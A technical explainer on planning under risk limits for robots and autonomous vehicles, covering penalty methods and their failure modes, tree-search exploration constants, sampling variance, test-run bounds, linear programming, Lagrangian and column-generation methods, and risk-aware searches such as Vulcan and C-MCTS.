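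The penalised version minimises cos x + c · sin x for a fixed coefficient c. Ramirez and colleagues prove that the best x is always at one end of the range, so no coefficient gives 30 degrees. If c is below 1, the best x is 90 degrees, where the cost is 0 but sin x is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the best x is 0, where sin x is 0 and the cost is 1. If c is exactly 1, the two ends tie.

Using the Lagrange multiplier as the coefficient does not help either. For ε = 0.5 the multiplier is about 0.577, and with that coefficient the total is about 1.15 at 30 degrees but only 0.58 at 90 degrees. The slope of the total is zero at 30 degrees, as the theory of multipliers requires, but the total there is the maximum over the whole range instead of a minimum.

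The plot is the same as for the robot, but upside down because both quantities should now be small. Plotted against each other, sin x and cos x trace a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. The straight line between the two ends of this arc is closer to the origin than the arc itself, so minimizing one quantity plus a fixed positive coefficient times the other always selects an end of the arc, never a point between them.

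If the objective and the limited quantity are both convex (bowl-shaped or straight), the trade-off curve has no such bulge, and the correct coefficient recovers the constrained solution. Ramirez and colleagues note that deep learning problems are rarely convex. The designer also cannot easily check for a bulge near the limit, because that would require solving the constrained problem first. Ramirez and colleagues did recover the missing solution at every limit they tested by adjusting the coefficient during the computation, with enough damping to stop it from swinging back and forth.

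Mixing also helps here if the limit only has to hold on average. Choosing each end of the range half the time gives an average cost of 0.5 and an average sin x of 0.5, which is much better than 0.87. But some limits have to hold in every case. In one of Ramirez and colleagues' examples, a neural network has to fit into the memory of a device. If half the customers received a tiny network and the other half received one nearly twice the memory limit, the average size would be within the limit, but the second half could not run their network.

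### Whether the plan may be random

The delivery robot raises the same question. On average, its mixture fails on 1% of trips. But on one trip in eleven the robot takes the short route, which has a 10% failure probability, and these trips account for about 91% of all failures. If the building manager's limit applies to the number of collisions per year, the mixture satisfies it and earns 0.41 points more per trip than the middle route. If the limit is meant to protect the people the robot meets on any given trip, the mixture violates it whenever the robot takes the short route.

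Ayton and Williams give practical reasons for preferring deterministic plans. Randomised policies are hard to execute reliably, especially with several agents, and deterministic plans are easier for the people who plan and track a mission to interpret and, if necessary, repeat. But Ayton and Williams also note that a computer can find the best randomised policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. An operator who insists on a deterministic plan therefore faces the harder calculation mentioned earlier and may have to accept a lower reward.

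A robot that makes many trips could take the short route on every eleventh trip instead of choosing at random. This gives the same averages, and anyone can check the schedule in advance. But the short route is no safer on those trips, and a schedule doesn't help with a single mission, such as sending one underwater vehicle to Europa.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) changes the constraint instead. It applies the limit at later points in the plan as well as to the average at the start, and proves that an optimal policy can then be deterministic. The robot's mixture would violate this limit, because the remaining risk is 10% once the robot has set off on the short route. In the paper's experiments, policies that met only the ordinary average limit often behaved pathologically. The new method avoided this and earned competitive rewards.

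It is less clear how often the missing plans matter in practice. *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* (Geibel, 2006) compares a weighted sum of reward and cost, which is a penalty in another form, with linear programming, which can find randomised policies. Geibel generated 20 random MDPs with 2 to 50 states and 2 to 4 actions per state, in which actions with high rewards also tended to have high costs. He varied the weight in the first method and the cost limit in the second, and compared the trade-offs that each could reach.

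The two methods performed about equally well, which Geibel calls very surprising. He found that the policies from linear programming very rarely randomised. He adds that one can construct problems by hand where linear programming does better.

The number of available plans may explain much of this. An MDP with 30 states and three actions in each has about 200 trillion deterministic policies, so the string can have many corners close together. Neighbouring corners usually differ in the action for just one state, so a designer who settles for the safer of the two loses only the effect of changing that action, which is often small.

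But real tasks often contain one decision that outweighs all the others, which a random MDP is unlikely to contain. The robot's choice of route determines almost everything about its trip, as would a vehicle's choice between a tunnel and a mountain pass. The designer can at least bound the loss. As shown earlier for repeated solving, no plan within the limit can earn more than P · (d − C) above a penalised plan with failure probability C. For the altered robot, the long route at the switching point gives a bound of 101 × 0.009 ≈ 0.91 points, which may be too small to justify further work. For the robot with the 45-point detour, the bound is 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 points.

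### Why a limit of zero is different

This difficulty does not arise if the limit is zero and some plan can meet it. The limit is then a vertical line at the left edge of the plot. The string has to start at the best plan on that edge, because no plan lies further left to hold the string above it. The best zero-risk plan is therefore always a corner.

Mixing plans cannot improve on it either, because an average failure probability of zero requires every plan in the mixture to have a failure probability of zero. Massiani and colleagues explain that a zero limit constrains each individual run instead of an average, so there is always a deterministic best policy. Safe and unsafe plans can tie at the penalty threshold, but the designer can choose a larger penalty.

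The same argument applies when the limit equals the lowest failure probability that any plan can achieve. If the altered robot is not allowed to stay put, the vertical line for a 0.1% limit passes through the point for the long route, and any penalty above 101.01 selects that route.

With infinitely many plans, reward can rise so steeply as the failure probability increases from zero that no finite penalty P is large enough to eliminate the risk. Suppose a robot chooses a speed v between 0 and 1, earns 100v points and fails with probability v². For P of at least 50, the best speed is 50/P. Even with P = 5,000, the robot moves at a speed of 0.01 and fails once in 10,000 trips on average, and only an infinite penalty would stop it completely. If the robot had only finitely many speeds to choose from, a large enough finite penalty would stop it, and the slowest speed above zero would determine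 how large that penalty must be.

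## What very large penalties do to search, learning and testing

The thresholds and switching points so far assume that the planner knows the exact value of every plan. For large problems, most planners estimate these values from simulated runs or train a neural network to predict them. The errors in these estimates grow with the penalty, so a penalty that selects the right plan when the values are exact can select a wrong one when they are estimated.

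### A rare failure in a thousand simulated runs

Suppose a route fails on 1 trip in 10,000 and the penalty is P = 100,000 points. A planner given the failure probability can multiply it by P to get the expected penalty, 10 points per trip. A planner that instead averages 1,000 simulated trips can never get this figure, because its estimate must be a multiple of 100.

| Failures in 1,000 runs | Chance | Estimated penalty per trip |
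|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 9.0% | 100 |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | 200 or more |

If a safe route earns 5 points less than the risky one before penalties, it is still better by 5 points after subtracting the expected penalty, but the planner takes the risky route nine times out of ten. If the safe route earns 50 points less, the risky route is better by 40 points, but the planner rejects it about one time in ten.

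Raising the penalty doesn't help. When the simulation contains no failures, the estimate is zero for every value of P.

The standard deviation of the penalty in a single run is P√(p(1 − p)), where p is the failure probability. Here that is about 1,000 points. Averaging n runs divides it by √n, so a thousand runs leave a standard error of about 32 points, and reducing that to 1 point takes about a million runs. If the penalty is ten times as large, the same precision takes a hundred times as many runs.

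If the model gives the probability that the next step ends in failure, the program can subtract P times that probability at each step instead of waiting for a failure to occur. Ayton and Williams write the penalty this way when they describe penalty methods. If all the route's risk lies in one doorway, every simulated trip through it then loses exactly 10 points. Subtracting the expected penalty helps much less when the danger follows a rare chain of events, because most runs never reach the state where the next step is risky.

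### The variance argument for driving

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) argues that this problem rules out relying on a penalty when accidents are as rare as they are on real roads. In its example, a car learning to overtake scores −r for a run with an accident and between −1 and 1 for any other run, depending on how well it overtakes.

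If an accident has probability p and penalty r, accidents lower the average score by pr. When pr is negligible, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can score higher than a careful one, so r has to be much larger than 1/p. The variance of the score is then about pr². If r = 10/p, for example, the expected penalty is 10 points for any p, but the number of runs needed to measure it grows quickly as p falls.

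| Accident probability p | Penalty r | Standard deviation per run | Runs for a standard error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 10 million | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 10 billion | 316,000 | 100 billion |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider an accident probability p of one in a billion. Their learning method, policy gradient, calculates the policy change that would make each run's actions more likely, multiplies it by the run's score, and averages the results over many runs. With a penalty r of 10 billion, a single accident outweighs billions of ordinary runs and discourages every action in its run, including the sensible ones. The usual correction is to subtract a typical score, called a baseline, before multiplying, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that estimating the baseline is just as hard. The learner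 also needs 1/p runs on average to encounter its first accident.

"Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving" concludes that safety should be a hard constraint outside the learned part of the system. The learned part chooses a target speed, a position across the road and, for every other vehicle, whether to give way, go ahead or keep clear. A conventional planner then looks for the path that best fits these choices. It rejects any path that leaves the road or comes close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at about the same time.

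The lower bound of 1/p runs holds for a program that learns about danger only from accidents in ordinary runs. It does not apply if the designer also penalises near misses, which are far more common than collisions, or starts many of the runs in dangerous situations.

The hard constraints also have limits. They depend on predictions of what other drivers will do, and each planned path covers only about one second. A car travelling at 16 metres per second, the speed used in one of the paper's calculations, needs about two seconds to stop, so the paper's example constraints leave the gap described earlier for controllers that plan only a short way ahead.

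Their experiment, in which cars from two sides merge across each other, gives little evidence of how well the design works. It used proprietary software and compared the design with nothing else, and they call it a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment. *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared a simulated car that had a separate safety supervisor with the same kind of learner without one. The supervised car had no collisions during training, while the unsupervised one crashed in 8.6% of training epochs. The supervised car also earned much more reward in the first 200 epochs, because crashes did not cut its runs short. This is evidence for a separate safety check, but it does not test the variance argument, since a learner that crashes so often has plenty of accidents to learn from.

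Taking safety out of the learned objective makes most sense when the designer can describe the danger in advance, as with a car about to leave the road, since a program then has little need to rediscover the rule from accidents. When nobody can state the danger as a rule, some estimate of risk still has to come from data.

### Simulating the dangerous runs more often

Importance sampling makes rare failures common in the simulation and then corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose the program raises the route's failure probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Failures are now 1,000 times too frequent, so the program multiplies each penalty by 1/1,000, which turns 100,000 points into 100. A thousand runs contain about 100 failures, so the estimate is close to 100 × 100/1,000 = 10 points. The standard deviation per run falls from 1,000 to 30, and the standard error over the thousand runs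 is about 0.95. Ordinary sampling would need more than a million runs to get a standard error that small.

This is especially useful for a planner that must choose its next action while the machine is moving and has time for only a few thousand runs. When a run involves many random events, the correction is the product of one ratio for each event, which is the event's true probability divided by its probability in the simulation.

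The designer has to know roughly how failures happen. Suppose half of the route's risk comes from pedestrians and half from burst tyres, and the program makes only the pedestrian accidents more frequent. In about 95% of batches of 1,000 runs, no tyre bursts and the estimate is close to 5 instead of 10. The standard error also looks small, so the results give no sign that half the risk is missing. Long chains of events cause a different problem, because the product of the ratios can vary so much that a few runs determine the whole average. This brings back the variance the method was supposed to remove.

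### Tree search and the range of returns

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible actions and outcomes by simulating runs from the current state. Its most common version, UCT, decides which action to simulate next by calculating for each one

average return + k · √(ln n / N)

where n is the number of runs through the current state, N is the number that took this action, and k is the exploration constant. It picks the action with the highest total, so an action with few runs gets a bonus.

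The right k depends on the scale of the returns. Schmöcker, Schnell and Dockhorn (2025) explain in *Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies* that the search picks actions almost uniformly when k is far larger than the average returns, and picks the action with the best average so far when k is far smaller. The original analysis of UCT assumed returns between 0 and 1. They show that the same guarantees for returns between a and b require multiplying k by b − a. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded samples is likely to be from its true mean.

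A large penalty stretches this range. Suppose the task returns lie between 0 and 100, and the search must choose between two safe actions worth 90 and 50. Ayton and Williams give √2 as the theoretical constant for returns between 0 and 1 in the simplest setting, so k should be about 141 here. UCT then gives the better action roughly 950 of 1,000 runs. If a penalty of 100,000 exists anywhere in the problem and the designer scales k to match, k is about 141,600 and the search barely distinguishes between the two safe actions, giving the better one roughly 501 runs.

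Keeping k at 141 causes the opposite fault. If an action is worth 90 on average but fails once in 10,000 runs, and that failure happens in the first run, its observed average is about −100,000. The bonus grows so slowly that the search would not return to the action until ln n reached about 500,000, which never happens in practice.

Plain UCT adds another error because it values a state by averaging all the runs through it. Suppose a state offers one safe action worth 90 and another that always fails. With k at 141,600, about 11 of 1,000 runs try the failing action, and the state's average is about −1,000. The search may then avoid a state from which the robot could have continued safely. Ayton and Williams's version of the formula uses the value of the best next action instead of the average, which gives 90. Their own planner, Vulcan, tracks the risk separately.

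Some programs adjust k automatically. One rule sets it to the difference between the highest and lowest values in the tree, so a single disastrous branch raises k everywhere. Schmöcker and colleagues point out that such rules are vulnerable to outliers, and recommend twice the standard deviation of all the action values in the tree. In a tree with 999 action values near 90 and one at −100,000, this lowers k from about 100,000 to about 6,300, which is still far larger than any difference between the safe actions. The recommended rule did best over a wide range of games and planning problems, but the scores in those tests had only one to four digits.

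Wissow and Asai (2023), in *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning*, argue against using one range of results for all actions in a state. That range is at least as wide as any single action's range, so they expect the search to explore too much. They instead base each action's exploration bonus on the standard deviation of its own results. In planning problems with predictable outcomes, this method outperformed a standard search method and tree searches with other bonuses.

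This rule works less well when failures are rare. If an action has not yet failed in the simulation, its results may hardly vary, so its bonus is small. If another action has a slightly higher average, the search is unlikely to return to the first one and discover the danger.

### Learned values and slower convergence

A neural network that predicts values usually learns by reducing its squared errors. If an unsafe state is worth −100,000, a 1% error there is 1,000 points, and its square is a million. Errors of 10 points in each of 10,000 safe states give the same total squared error. Training may therefore improve the prediction for one unsafe state while making the predictions for thousands of safe ones worse. An error of 10 points could reverse the ranking of the delivery robot's middle and long routes, which earn 92 and 90.

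A penalty far above its threshold does no harm in an exact planner, but a network must learn the drop in value between recoverable and irrecoverable states, which grows with the penalty. If the network spreads even 0.1% of a 100,000-point drop onto the neighbouring safe states, their estimated values fall by 100 points. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

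Many learning programs clip or rescale rewards to keep training stable, and this can undo the designer's choice of penalty. If the program clips every reward to the range −1 to 1, a delivery worth 100 becomes 1 and a penalty of 100,000 becomes −1, so one failure cancels one delivery instead of a thousand. Dividing every reward by 100,000 preserves the ratio of penalty to delivery reward, but it shrinks the 2-point difference between the two routes to 0.00002, which is probably smaller than the network's error.

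The program can avoid the difference in scale by training one network to predict task reward and another to predict failures. Belouadah and colleagues keep separate value networks for reward and cost. If the program then combines the two predictions with a fixed P, the penalty still magnifies errors in the failure prediction. With P = 100,000, an error of 0.001 in the failure probability changes the score by 100 points.

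Even modest penalties can slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the reward for entering the lava in their Lava Gridworld from −5 to 0. The agent starts next to the lava, and a quarter of the time a random action replaces the one it chose. It learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table of action values and corrects it after every step. They averaged the results over 70 training runs of 10,000 episodes each. The agent took longer to settle on a policy when the penalty was large, but the policy it settled on sooner with small penalties was unsafe. They found a similar pattern in the chain-walk when they calculated the values from a known model.

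The published learning times are on a relative scale, so they do not show how severe the slowdown was. But the largest penalty was only five times the reward for reaching the goal, and designers often use much higher ratios.

The learning rule may be one reason for the slowdown. Each correction moved an entry 10% of the way towards the latest result, so an entry starting from zero needs 38 corrections to come within 0.01 of −0.5, and 59 to come within 0.01 of −5. Accidental slips matter more, because with a lava reward of −5, one slip can change an entry by about 0.5, half the reward for reaching the goal. The program then needs many ordinary steps to correct the entry. At a penalty of 100,000, the same slip would change the entry by 10,000.

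### Ill-conditioned optimisation

Many planners for robots and vehicles use gradient descent, which adjusts a path in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the total cost fastest. Gradient descent works badly on ill-conditioned problems, where the cost curves much more sharply in one direction than in another.

We can show this by adding a second variable to the earlier example. Suppose the task is to minimise (x − 3)² + (y − 2)², with a squared penalty of w(x − 1)² whenever x is above 1. In that region the curvature is 2 + 2w in the x direction and 2 in the y direction. A step size of 1/(2 + 2w) brings x to its best value at once, and a step size more than twice as large makes x overshoot by more each time. But with a step size of 1/(2 + 2w), y needs many steps to get close to its best value.

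| Weight w | Ratio of curvatures | Steps to reduce the error in y to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 10 | 11 | 49 |
| 100 | 101 | 463 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 4,608 |

Raising the penalty to bring x closer to the limit makes the rest of the plan slower to compute, even though the penalty does not involve y.

A penalty proportional to the violation adds no curvature, but it makes the slope change abruptly at the limit. With a step size of 0.01 and w = 5, just above the threshold of 4, a solver at x = 1.01 moves to about 1.00. With w = 1,000, it jumps to −8.95, far to the safe side of the limit at x = 1, then moves slowly back until it crosses the limit and jumps again.

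Belouadah and colleagues describe the same overshooting in reinforcement learning with a risk limit. A correction strong enough to work quickly where the risk changes slowly with the policy's parameters overshoots where the risk changes steeply. To avoid this, they divide their squared penalty by the square of the local steepness, which makes the correction proportional to the estimated distance back to the limit.

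Massiani and colleagues point to augmented Lagrangian methods, which adjust the penalty during the computation to keep it small but sufficient. In the two-variable example, adding the multiplier term 4(x − 1) gives the right answer for any w, so the designer can leave w at 1, which keeps the ratio of curvatures at 2.

Computer arithmetic also loses detail when numbers are very large. Neural networks often store numbers in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. Near −100 million, the values this format can store are 8 apart, so a planner cannot distinguish two plans whose scores differ by 2 points. This matters when every plan carries some risk, because the penalty is then part of every score.

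### Minus infinity as a penalty

Some designers avoid choosing P by giving unsafe states a value of minus infinity. In an exact planner this works well if the machine must never fail and some policy can achieve that, because any plan with a finite score ranks above every plan that might fail. Discounting also doesn't weaken a distant penalty, since a fraction of infinity is still infinite. Ayton and Williams do this in the exhaustive version of their planner. When a possible history breaks the rule that keeps the plan within its risk limit, the planner gives it a value of minus infinity and never takes the action that leads to it.

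*Robust optimal policies for Markov decision processes with safety-threshold constraints* (Dimitrova, Fu and Topcu, 2016) notes that an earlier penalty method could exclude violations only with a reward of minus infinity. The paper gets the same result without infinite numbers by finding the safe actions first. Its algorithm starts with all states except the forbidden ones and discards any action that could lead outside this set. It then removes every state that has no actions left and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The planner then maximises reward using only the remaining actions. Finding the safe actions depends only on which outcomes are possible, so errors in their probabilities don't affect it.

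When every action carries some risk, an infinite penalty makes an exact planner rate them all equally, as with the guaranteed floor on total reward discussed earlier. A planner that averages simulated runs behaves erratically, because an action looks normal until its first simulated failure, after which its average stays at minus infinity and no exploration bonus can raise it.

An infinite penalty can also break the calculation. In standard computer arithmetic, zero times infinity gives NaN ("not a number"). A planner that multiplies the value of every state by the probability of reaching it next will therefore get NaN whenever an unsafe state has a probability of exactly zero, which leaves the safest actions without a usable score. In a neural network, one NaN can spread through the parameters and ruin the training run. Replacing infinity with a huge finite number prevents the error but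 brings back the problems of sampling and conditioning.

### How many test runs a failure rate needs

After solving the problem, the designer still has to check how often the finished policy fails. Suppose it completes n independent test runs without a failure. If its failure probability is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, so the designer can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If any run fails, the test has to be longer.

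| Failures during the test | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |

The designer should choose the length of the test beforehand, because extending it after each failure until the result is acceptable gives less than 95% confidence.

A policy needs to be much better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. One with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. At 1 in 100,000 the chance is 74%, and at 1 in a million it is 97%.

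Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety when the designer tested many policies and picked one that passed. If 20 policies each fail on average once in 10,000 runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one completes 30,000 runs without a failure. A designer who picks a policy this way should test it again on fresh runs. The test conditions also have to resemble real use, because clean runs in empty corridors are not evidence that a policy is safe in crowded ones.

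For the accident rate of one in a billion that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss, the test would need three billion runs without an accident. Their merging manoeuvre lasts about 25 seconds, so the runs would take nearly 2,400 years of continuous driving. Moving safety out of the learned objective and into a fixed rule lets engineers check the rule by analysis, though it does not shorten the test.

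### Telling the faults apart

| Symptom | Likely fault | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen plan changes when the random seed changes | Too few simulated runs contain a failure | The number of failures behind each estimate |
| Tree search divides its runs almost equally between safe actions of very different value | The exploration constant is too large | The number of runs per action after reducing the constant |
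| Tree search drops an action after one bad run | The exploration constant is too small | Whether the action recovers with forced extra runs |
| A network ranks safe actions wrongly, and lowering P improves the ranking | Errors in unsafe states dominate training | The network's error on safe states alone |
| Raising P tenfold changes nothing | The program clips rewards, or no switching point lies between the two values | The reward that actually reaches the learning rule |
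| The solver swings across the limit or needs tiny steps | The problem is ill-conditioned | Whether a smaller sufficient penalty makes it settle |
| Scores become "not a number", or all actions tie | The penalty is infinite | Transitions with zero probability, and states where every action is risky |
| Tests are clean but the machine fails in use | The test was too short or too easy | The bound 3/n, and how the test conditions differ from real ones |

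The designer can also shrink the task to a map small enough for exact dynamic programming, then run both that and the sampling or learning solver on it. If both plans are wrong, the problem is in the penalty, the task reward or the list of unsafe states. If only the sampled or learned plan is wrong, the solver needs fixing and the penalty may be fine.

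## Solving the constrained problem directly

A planner that takes the risk limit as an input can find plans that no penalty would produce, because it compares each plan's failure probability with the limit instead of converting it into points. Some of these methods limit an average over many runs, while others limit every run or rule out violations altogether. Stricter requirements usually take more computation.

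### Linear programming

A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of unknown numbers, subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Standard software solves programmes with millions of unknowns. To turn a planning problem into one, as de Nijs and Stuckey (2020) explain in *Risk-Aware Conditional Replanning for Globally Constrained Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, the designer makes the unknowns the probabilities of what the machine will do. Let x(t, s, a) be the probability that at step t the machine is in state s and takes action a. For a single machine and a limit d on the whole run, the programme is:

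maximise Σ r(s, a) · x(t, s, a), over all t, s and a

Σₐ x(1, s, a) = the probability of starting in s

Σₐ′ x(t+1, s′, a′) = Σₛ,ₐ T(s′ | s, a) · x(t, s, a)

Σ c(s, a) · x(t, s, a) ≤ d, over all t, s and a

with every x at least zero. The second and third lines are flow equations, which make the probability that arrives in a state equal the probability that leaves it. If the robot enters a corridor with probability 0.4 and the corridor leads to the lift three times out of four, it adds 0.3 to the probability of being at the lift one step later. The last line is the risk limit, where c(s, a) is the probability that the action leads to an unsafe state.

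The solution contains the policy. In state s at step t, the machine should take action a with probability

x(t, s, a) / Σₐ′ x(t, s, a′)

In Szepesvári's two-state example, the machine starts on the left with probability 0.75, and the programme gives "left and move" a probability of 0.25. Dividing 0.25 by 0.75 gives the optimal probability of moving from the left, one third. If the plan never visits a state, that state's total probability is zero and the formula gives 0/0. The designer should still choose a sensible action there in case the model is wrong.

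The delivery robot makes only one decision, so the programme has four unknowns that add up to 1. When the middle route earns 92 points, the solution is to always take it. When roadworks lower that to 90.5, the solution is to take the short route with probability 1/11 and the long route otherwise, which is the best mixture within the 1% limit.

The method handles any limit on an expected total, including a limit on the probability of failure if the first failure ends the run. Its drawback is the number of unknowns, which reaches a million with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps. The program has to work out the reward and risk for each unknown before it can start. Most of the unknowns turn out to be zero, so a method by Trevizan and others, which de Nijs and Stuckey describe, starts with the states near the beginning and adds new ones only when the current solution reaches them.

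### Why a plan without randomness is harder to find

The linear programme's solution can choose between actions at random, which a deterministic plan cannot do. Suppose a robot can make up to three extra deliveries on its round, with at most 0.01 expected collisions.

| Extra delivery | Reward | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.006 |
| B | 8 | 0.005 |
| C | 7 | 0.005 |

The linear programme's solution is a random plan that always makes delivery A, makes delivery B 80% of the time and earns 16.4 points on average. A deterministic plan cannot include both A and B because together they exceed the limit. Rounding the random plan by dropping B leaves only A, for 10 points. The best deterministic plan makes B and C, for 15 points, but rounding does not find it because it leaves out A, which the random plan always makes.

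*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) shows that planning under a strict budget is NP-hard even with one state and two actions. The proof uses the knapsack problem, an NP-hard problem in which someone has to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. At each step the agent either takes an item or leaves it, so 40 items give about a trillion combinations.

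Ayton and Williams describe the usual exact method, which adds a yes-or-no variable to the linear programme for every state-action pair. Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables.

An approximate answer is easier to compute. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives an algorithm that divides the risk limit among the possible futures. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability and the remaining limit is 1%, the planner might allow 1% in each state, or 2% in one and none in the other. The algorithm rounds these allowances to a coarse grid to keep the number of cases manageable. The resulting plan earns at least as much as the best plan within the limit, but may exceed the limit by up to a small amount that the designer chooses.

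If the plan can exceed its limit by at most 0.1 percentage points, the designer can set the limit to 0.9% and be sure of staying within 1%. But the plan is then only guaranteed to earn at least as much as the best plan with a 0.9% limit, so the designer of the delivery robot can't rely on the middle route.

### Adjusting the multiplier

Lagrangian methods keep the penalised problem and let the program find the penalty. The program solves the problem with a penalty λ, called the multiplier, measures the failure probability C of the resulting plan, and then updates

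λ ← λ + step size × (C − d)

with a minimum of zero. The multiplier rises when the plan breaks the limit and falls when there is room to spare. Each round is an ordinary planning problem, so existing software can solve it.

For the original delivery robot, suppose the program starts with a multiplier of 50 and a step size of 500. The short route scores highest but fails 10% of the time, 9 percentage points above the limit, so the multiplier rises by 500 × 0.09 = 45, to 95. The middle route now scores highest. Its failure probability equals the limit, so the multiplier stays at 95, and the program has found the right plan in two rounds.

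With the middle route at 90.5 points, the same procedure never settles:

| Round | Multiplier | Best plan | Change per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Short route | +45 |
| 2 | 95 | Short route | +45 |
| 3–11 | 140 down to 104 | Long route | −4.5 |
| 12 | 99.5 | Short route | +45 |
| 13–22 | 144.5 down to 104 | Long route | −4.5 |
| 23 | 99.5 | Short route | +45 |

From round 12 onwards, the planner repeats a cycle, choosing the short route once and then the long route ten times. Averaged over a cycle, it fails 1% of the time and earns 90.9 points, exactly matching the best mixture. But no single plan in the cycle achieves this result. A program that stops at an arbitrary round and returns its latest plan has a one in eleven chance of returning the short route, which fails ten times as often as the limit allows.

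Averaging the multiplier instead of the plans doesn't help. Its average over a cycle is 122, and with that value the planner always takes the long route. A smaller step size shrinks the swings but doesn't change the pattern. If the step size shrinks towards zero over time, the multiplier converges to 101.01, where the two routes tie, and the planner keeps switching between them. The program therefore has to keep the plans from the whole cycle and pick one at random before each trip.

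The step size can also cause an unnecessary cycle. With the middle route back at 92 points and a step size of 20,000, the multiplier jumps from 50 to 1,850 and then falls by 180 per round, through 410 and 230 to 50 again. It skips the range from 88.9 to 222.2 every time, so the planner never finds the middle route. With a step size of 5, the multiplier takes 87 rounds to reach that range. A designer who uses a Lagrangian method therefore has to choose a step size instead of a penalty.

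Column generation avoids both the step size and the cycle. De Nijs and Stuckey use a version by Yost and Washburn, in which a small linear programme finds the best mixture of all the plans found so far. Its solution also gives a new price for risk, and the planner looks for a plan that does better at that price. For the robot with the 90.5-point middle route, the calculation is short:

| Round | Price of risk | New plan | Best mixture so far | Average reward |
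|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | Staying put | Staying put | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Short route | Short on 10% of trips, otherwise staying put | 10 |
| 3 | 1,000 | Long route | Short on 1 trip in 11, otherwise long | 90.9 |
| 4 | 101.01 | None better | The same | 90.9 |

The fourth round shows that no other plan can improve the mixture, so the program stops. If the middle route had been worth 92 points, the fourth round would have found it, and the next mixture would have consisted of that route alone.

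### Search that keeps a separate account of risk

When a problem has too many states to list, the planner has to search from the current state. A limit on the whole plan's risk makes this harder, because whether a risky branch is acceptable depends on the risk of all the others. Vulcan, a tree search by Ayton and Williams, replaces that limit with a stricter condition that it can check on each possible history separately.

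For every history that ends safely, Vulcan calculates the odds of failure along the way:

(probability of failing somewhere along these actions) / (probability of getting through them)

The algorithm accepts the history if the odds of failure are no greater than the limit. For a fixed sequence of actions that fails with probability p, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the machine succeeds with probability 1 − p. If failed runs count as zero, the average of the odds is (1 − p) × p/(1 − p) = p, which is the failure probability. Ayton and Williams prove that the same is true for a plan with many branches. So if no history has odds above the limit, the plan's failure probability cannot exceed the limit either.

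The search works like UCT. It simulates a history up to the planning horizon and checks the condition. If the history fails the check, the program deletes the last action in that history. If a state has no actions left, the program deletes the action that led to that state. When time runs out, a clean-up pass checks the immediate outcomes that the search never sampled.

The stricter condition can exclude good plans. The delivery robot's middle route fails exactly 1% of the time, so its odds of failure are 0.01/0.99, or about 1.01%. Vulcan would reject it and take the long route, for a loss of two points. A limit of 1.02% would allow the middle route.

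The loss can be larger when risks differ between branches. If a corridor is blocked on one trip in ten and the detour then carries a 5% risk, the plan fails on only 0.5% of all trips. Vulcan still rejects the detour under a 1% limit, because the histories that include it exceed the limit on their own. Some designers would prefer this, since it protects people when the corridor is blocked as well as on average.

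Ayton and Williams measured how much reward Vulcan loses in a gambling game with three machines, each with a small risk of ending the game. With two to eight plays, the exhaustive version of Vulcan earned between 0% and 3.3% less than the best deterministic plan. At six plays, it was about 600 times faster than the exact method with yes-or-no variables. With ten plays, RAO*, a search method guided by estimates of future reward and risk, took almost an hour to find the best plan. Vulcan needed about five minutes to return complete plans every time, and these earned 1.2% less on average.

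If Vulcan stops early, its guarantee covers only the part of the tree it has explored. In the ten-play game, very short searches sometimes appeared to earn more than longer ones because they had not yet found the histories that broke the condition. The same caution applies to the largest test, in which Vulcan spent three minutes planning for a simulated exploration vehicle with about 35 trillion possible histories.

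RAO* also discards actions, but its test is weaker. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) point out in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* that some unacceptable actions pass the test along with all the acceptable ones, so the program still has to check each action that remains.

*C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) learns its risk estimates before deployment. It runs a tree search in an accurate simulator with many different multipliers, which produces both safe and unsafe runs, and uses these runs to train several neural networks to predict an action's future cost. "Cost" here means whatever the limit applies to, such as collisions. During operation, the program uses no multiplier. Before adding an action to the tree, it sums the cost already incurred on the path and the predicted future cost, and discards the action if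 the total exceeds the limit.

This allows the search to use a fast, rough model of the world, because the safety estimate comes from the accurate one. It also makes safety depend on the networks. When their predictions for an action disagree too much, the program ignores them, and the published algorithm keeps the action in the tree. The networks are most likely to disagree about unfamiliar states, so the program may skip the safety check there. A cautious designer could discard such actions instead, but the robot might then have none left.

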